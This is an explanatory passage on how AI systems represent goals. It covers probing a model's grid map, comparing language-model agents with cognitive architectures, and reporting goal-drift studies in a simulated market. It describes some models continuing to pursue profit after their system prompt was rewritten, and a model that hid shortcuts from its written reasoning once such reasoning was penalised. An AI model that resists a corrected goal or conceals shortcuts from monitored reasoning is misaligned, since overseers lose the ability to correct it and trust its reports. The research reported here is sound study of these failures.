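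To find out what the model represented, Arghal and colleagues recorded its activations just before it began to reason and just after it finished. They trained one probe to predict what was in a cell from these activations and the cell's coordinates. A linear probe was only 39 percent accurate on 11-by-11 grids, but a small neural network reached 76 percent. The resulting map was blurred and often showed the goal in several neighbouring cells, though the cell rated most likely to contain the goal was on average less than two steps from the right one, even on the largest grids. The map contained little detail about walls.

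Mistaken beliefs about the grid might explain some of the model's mistakes, but the evidence is suggestive at best. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map, as if the model had planned sensibly with a poor map. However, an imprecise map will also make some wrong moves look right by chance, and the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better overall than they fitted the single most probable map.

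Another probe tried to predict the next ten moves all at once:

| What the probe predicted | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Type of each cell | 75% | 60% |
| Next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |

Guessing would get the next move right 25 percent of the time. For sequences of five or more moves, the probe instead did better with activations from before reasoning than with those from after it. Before reasoning, it got the first five moves all correct in 7.3 percent of cases, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing. Arghal and colleagues conclude that reasoning shifts the model's activations from the layout and the longer route toward the next step. The activations may also still encode the layout and the route after reasoning, but in a form that these probes can't read.

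The interventions were much less successful than those on the Sokoban networks. Arghal and colleagues moved the player or the goal to create a second grid that required a different move, then patched activations from one grid's run into the other's. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, while patching all the layers together always did. The all-layer result is limited evidence, because replacing every layer at the grid's tokens is close to giving the model the other grid, and replacing every layer just before the answer is close to copying the answer. The experiments establish that the activations contain a rough map and a short plan, but not that the model uses them to choose its moves.

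### Language model agents as architectures

A language model becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop, carries out the actions it writes and adds the results to its text. Sumers and colleagues argued in 2023 that such agents have much in common with cognitive architectures built on production systems. Where a rewriting rule replaces part of a string, a language model takes a string X and extends it:

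X → XY

A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text, so one can think of it as an enormous set of production rules that apply with various probabilities. A prompt changes which continuations are likely, and a surrounding program controls when the model runs and what text it receives.

| Function | Production system | Language model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Symbols that conditions match | Text the model can currently read |
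| Current goal | Goal chunk or description of a state | Sentence in the prompt or entry in a task list |
| Know-how | Rules | Weights, program code and skill files |
| Choice of action | Fixed criteria or stored utilities | Probabilities that the weights produce |
| Learning | New rules, adjusted utilities | Training, or new notes and files |

A skill file is a document describing how to do one kind of task, which the agent reads when that task comes up. Although it has a triggering condition like a production rule, it works more like the written instructions in the air traffic model. It has no effect until the model uses its weights to interpret it. The model needs no second file explaining how to read the first, so Ryle's regress stops at the weights. Only training can move the know-how from the file into the weights, much as production compilation turns instructions into production rules.

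The goal in a prompt is an explicit description of a state to bring about, which the agent, its user or another program can read and replace. A task list adds the subgoals that a goal stack would hold and, unlike human memory, keeps them word for word. In these respects, a language model agent has a clearer record of its goals than people seem to have.

An ACT-R rule that tests for the goal of landing a plane can't fire without that goal. A language model has no such test. The sentence stating the goal influences the next token along with the rest of the text, and how much it counts depends on the weights. Taatgen's PRIMs system is a closer parallel than standard ACT-R because a goal in PRIMs only makes some actions more likely, and other influences can outweigh it.

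### Goals that stay in the prompt and lose their influence

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift, which is how far an agent departs from a written goal over a long task. The agent manages investments in a simulated market. Its system prompt, the text that sets out its role, gives it one of two goals, maximising profits or minimising carbon emissions, and no stock serves both. During the simulation, the agent receives news and emails that favour the other goal but contain no instruction to switch.

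The main score compares two runs:

drift = φ_b − φ_e

φ_b is the share of the available money that the agent puts into the right stocks when nothing pushes it the other way, and φ_e is the share under pressure. If the shares are 80 and 60 percent, drift is 0.2. Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024. When the prompt simply stated the goal of profit, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. When the goal was low emissions, it ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Telling the agents that this was their "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly, and with such a prompt the best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed almost entirely on course for more than 100,000 tokens.

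In another version, the agents first had to pursue one goal for a while as a means to the other. The longer this phase lasted, the more they kept pursuing the first goal afterwards. They also kept stocks they no longer had any reason to hold. Arike and colleagues found that drift was correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the text as it became longer.

Newer models do much better on the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift under pressure in any model except GPT-4o-mini, the only one from the earlier study. They then let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 steps and had other models take over with access to its full history. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting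 on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

An even more direct test is to change the stored goal itself. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal instead. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, even though low emissions was now the only goal in their system prompt. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched.

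In these results, the record of past actions seems able to outweigh the goal. Forgetting can explain a lost subgoal in the Tower of Hanoi, but it can't explain these results in the same way, because the goal is still in the text exactly as written. The record works a little like a habit, except that an agent can acquire it from another agent by reading a record of that agent's actions.

Some of the apparent drift may be confusion about instructions. Several models put new money into the right stocks but kept the old ones, and GPT-5-mini stopped keeping them when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks it already held. Drift is also not just disobedience to the system prompt. Qwen3-235B was among the models most prone to drift, yet when a user's message openly contradicted the prompt, it followed the prompt more often than any model except the two GPT-5 models. Results in a simulated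 emergency room also differed from those in the market, so a model's score in one setting is a poor predictor of its score in another.

An agent's written reasoning can mislead readers about the goal that governs its actions, even though the agent produces it just before acting. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. The drop therefore didn't mean that the model took fewer shortcuts. Google gives the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.
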